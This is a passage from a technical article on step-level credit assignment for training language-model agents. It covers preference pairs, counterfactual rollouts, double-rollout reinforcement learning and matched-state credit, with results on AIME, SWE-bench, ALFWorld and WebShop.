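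Doing this at every step takes a lot of compute. For an attempt with 50 actions, ten continuations of two actions at every step make 1,000 continuations, or about 500 full attempts if the average continuation is half an attempt long. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026), which trains on step-level DPO pairs, avoids this computation with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that extends a weighted set of partial solutions together. *GPO* (2025) uses simulated continuations to find the most critical step in a piece of reasoning, then restarts from there. Because of the winner's curse, a developer who builds a pair at that step should label it with fresh continuations.

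The estimated rate also depends on the model that finishes the task. Reading the test, for example, helps only if the model can use what it finds. After a round of training, the rates may change, and so may their order.

### Pairs at the step where two attempts diverge

Tree search produces such comparisons as it runs. It tries several actions from one state, follows them further, and keeps an estimated value for each. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes MCTS-DPO, which builds step-level pairs from actions with high and low values. Those values come from the model's evaluation of its own work, so a longer search won't remove a consistent bias in them.

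*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) is an early method for autonomous agents. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) groups it with methods that get evidence about intermediate steps from search or extra continuations.

The survey also describes CausalFlow, which changes steps in a failed attempt and checks the outcome to find the step that caused the failure. It then pairs the wrong step with the corrected one. A check like this also needs several continuations from the original step. If the agent would succeed half the time from that point anyway, a single continuation will seem to correct a harmless step half the time.

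Verma builds pairs from the logs of a web agent without restarting anything. A program called a guardrail marks each step as a pass or a fail. The code groups steps that have the same web address, page content and goal. Within a group, it pairs each passing action with each failing action from a different attempt. In one such pair, the preferred action sets a priority field to "High", as the goal specified, and the rejected action sets it to "Low".

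The final result of the attempt doesn't affect these labels, so a bad step can't pass just because the attempt succeeded by luck. But the guardrail can catch only mistakes that are visible at that step, and its errors become errors in the labels. Pairing every pass with every fail also exaggerates the amount of evidence, since five passing steps and four failing ones make 20 pairs from nine observations.

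According to Verma, pairing whole trajectories instead lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. That figure comes from TGPO, a separate web-agent project, not from Verma's own training runs.

### Was the correct answer a guess?

Restoring a state is easy when a model reasons in text and uses no tools, because the state is just the text so far. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) used this in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* to measure how often a correct answer follows from the reasoning before it. They took solutions to mathematics problems from two models, kept the first 90% of the reasoning, and had the model finish it again. For short, correct solutions to hard problems, the new endings were correct only 74% of the time on average. The answer checker was almost perfect on these problems, so most of the disagreement came from the model's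 guessing. Continuations of wrong solutions often reached the right answer.

They then built this check into group-relative reinforcement learning, the training method in Sakib's experiments. Their version samples 16 attempts at each problem, continues each truncated attempt eight times, and uses the average result as the reward. If an attempt with a wrong answer earns an above-average reward, they replace it with one of its correct continuations. Eight continuations give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points when the true rate is 74%.

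The table gives results on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training | Nemotron-3-Nano | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.6% | 87.1% |
| Ordinary group-relative | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| The same with 128 attempts per problem | 91.9% | 87.5% |
| Double rollout | 95.4% | 90.0% |

Double rollout roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling, while 128 attempts per problem multiply the computation for each training step by eight. The extra computation therefore helped more when it was used to check attempts than to make new ones. But the margins are small. An AIME benchmark has 30 problems, so Nemotron's 3.9-point lead is little more than one problem. Qian and colleagues also report, for every trained model, the checkpoint with the best total score on three years of the AIME, which inflates all the results. Nemotron did no better with double rollout than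 with ordinary training on one of two coding tests.

The result depends on where the developer cuts the reasoning. Keeping a quarter of it or less made Nemotron worse than before training, because the average then mostly measures how hard the problem is. Keeping 99% gave 90.6%, because the kept text often already contains the answer. The number of continuations mattered less, and even two per attempt gave 94.6%.

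The method doesn't use preference pairs, but the same averages could be used to label them. With eight continuations each, Fisher's test would distinguish a partial solution whose continuations all succeed from one with three or fewer successes.

### Copying a software environment

The state of a software agent includes files, installed packages and running programs, so restoring it requires an exact copy of the environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, used such copies to train a 14-billion-parameter model. For each attempt, they selected up to four steps, favouring those where the model was unsure or changed files. They restored the state before each step, sampled a different action, and let the agent finish. The original action's credit was the original result minus the alternative result, so it was 1 if only the original attempt succeeded, −1 if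 only the alternative did, and 0 otherwise. They used this credit for group-relative reinforcement learning, not DPO.

To check that tasks were repeatable, Li, Wang and colleagues ran each task's known correct solution three times, in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and the tests in a different order. They kept a task only if every test gave the same result all three times. This discarded 166 tasks (6.8%) from one collection and 9.4% from another, and left 3,472 for training. Most of the 166 depended on the order of items in a set, randomised hashing or time zones. For tasks that use the network, they also froze all package versions and replayed recorded web responses.

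On SWE-bench Verified, the trained model solved 41.7% of tasks, averaged over three training runs. A model trained with ordinary group-relative training for the same time on the same hardware solved 36.7%. The continuations were short, at about 440 tokens compared with 3,200 for a full attempt, but copying and restoring the environment took longer than running them. In a smaller experiment, the advantage disappeared when the team made restoring and replaying take four times as long.

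The agent's own choices still vary, so comparing an attempt with one alternative continuation is as weak as comparing A and B after running each once. With four extra continuations per attempt, using one at each of four steps gave 36.2%, two at each of two steps gave 35.8%, and all four at one step gave 35.0%. Each figure comes from one small training run, so the ranking may be due to chance, though it fits the earlier argument for making many comparisons rather than repeating each one many times.

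The team also tested a rule that replaces an attempt with a better-scoring continuation, much as a developer might pick the best run as "chosen". With equal computing time and three training runs each, this rule reached 34.4%, compared with 33.3% for ordinary training and 36.2% for using the same continuations to credit the difference.

One unlucky comparison run can affect many updates when several candidates share it. Shen, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to edit the written instructions that an agent follows. They run the old instructions and eight edited versions once each on the same query, and reward the edits that score higher than the old instructions. Suppose the scores are pass or fail, the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and none of the edits makes any difference. The old instructions then fail 40% of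 the time, and when they do, about five of the eight useless edits earn a reward.

### When the state cannot be restored

A developer who can't restore a state can look for a state that several existing attempts happened to reach. This requires no extra runs, but usually leaves very few results for each action.

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Eight attempts reached the same state. Seven took the same action, and six of those succeeded. The eighth took a different action and also succeeded. GiGPO, an earlier method, gives the rare action positive credit based on that one success. The share of states with such lopsided evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training, because a better model mostly takes one action in a given state and only occasionally tries the others.

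Their method, evidence-calibrated policy optimisation, first shrinks each action's average result towards the average for the state:

$$
\tilde\mu_u = \frac{n_u\,\bar G_u + \kappa\,\mu}{n_u + \kappa} .
$$

Here *n_u* is the number of times attempts took action *u*, *Ḡ_u* is its average result, μ is the average over all attempts at that state, and κ is 2. The method rescales these values, then multiplies them by a gate that is close to the share of the variation in results that the choice of action explains. In the ALFWorld example, ignoring any discount for later rewards, the formulas give:

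| | Common action (6 of 7) | Rare action (1 of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | 0.857 | 1 |
| After shrinkage | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| Credit after rescaling | −0.45 | 1.34 |
| Credit after the gate | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Nearly all of the protection here comes from the gate. Shrinkage alone still ranks the rare, lucky action first. With only two actions, it can never change their order, because one always starts above the shared average and the other below it. A developer who used the shrunken averages to label a DPO pair would therefore still choose the rare action. The Bayesian rule for pass rates handles this case better, because it gives the common action a 62% chance of being the better one, which is too uncertain for a label.

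The method raised success from 87.5% with GiGPO to 92.7% on ALFWorld, and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are averages over three training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With a larger model, the gains were 1.1 and 2.3 points, respectively. Shrinkage and the gate each added about two points on ALFWorld when used alone.

#### Weighting pairs by their evidence

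Zhang, Shi and colleagues turn matched states into preference pairs. They also match states on progress, because an agent can see the same thing at different stages of a task. In one household task, an agent stood empty-handed at the same countertop on two visits, but on one of them it had already found and moved the object it needed. Any action on that visit would look better than it was because of the earlier progress.

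They divide the eight attempts at each task into two halves. One half supplies two different actions from the same situation, and the other half supplies the results that decide which action is better. The pair's weight is

$$
c = |\hat u| \cdot \frac{n}{n+\kappa} \cdot q ,
$$

where *û* is the difference between the two actions' success rates, *n* is the number of supporting attempts for the action that has fewer, κ is a constant, and *q* depends on whether the match was exact or approximate. The loss for a pair has the same form as DPO's, except that it averages the log-ratios over tokens and measures them from the model that collected the attempts. It is an addition to a group-relative method called GraphGPO.

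The weight matters because there is little evidence for many of the actions. In 78% of 1,990 pairs from WebShop, one of the actions had only one supporting attempt. If two actions both succeed 60% of the time and each has one result, the results will differ in 48% of comparisons, and the contrast will then be as large as possible even though the actions are equally good. The average contrast in the data was 0.78, and the average weight after the corrections was 0.21.

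An experiment on WebShop with a model of 4 billion parameters tested both precautions separately, with three training runs for each combination.

| | Results from the other half | Results from the same half |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by evidence | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Equal weights | 80.5% | 78.1% |

GraphGPO reached 78.2% without any pairs, so pairs built with neither precaution added nothing, while fresh results and evidence weights together added about four points. Success rates varied by three to four points between training runs, but each precaution helped in all three runs. The method adds pairs to reinforcement learning rather than using plain DPO, and its weights are simpler than a significance test. The results are still direct evidence that how noisy pairs are handled can determine whether they help at all.

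Matching has its own limits. Each update drew on 128 attempts but yielded only about four pairs early in training and two near the end, and about a third of the updates had none. The methods also differ in what they need and in what happens when they don't have it:

| Work | What it trains with | What it needs | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | DPO pairs | Logged attempts that reach the same page, and a step checker | No pair |
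| Qian and colleagues | Group-relative learning | The reasoning so far, as text | Tools would need restoring too |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Group-relative learning | An exact copy of the environment | No comparison at that step |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | Group-relative learning | States that several attempts reach | Credit for the whole attempt |
| Zhang, Shi and colleagues | Weighted pairs and group-relative learning | Attempts that match in state and progress | The group-relative update alone |

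A developer who uses only DPO can't fall back on a group-relative update. Without a matching state or a reliable step checker, they can either drop the pair or train on whole trajectories with a soft label near one half. Some actions, such as sending an email or paying for an order, are irreversible, so a developer can safely repeat them only in a simulator.
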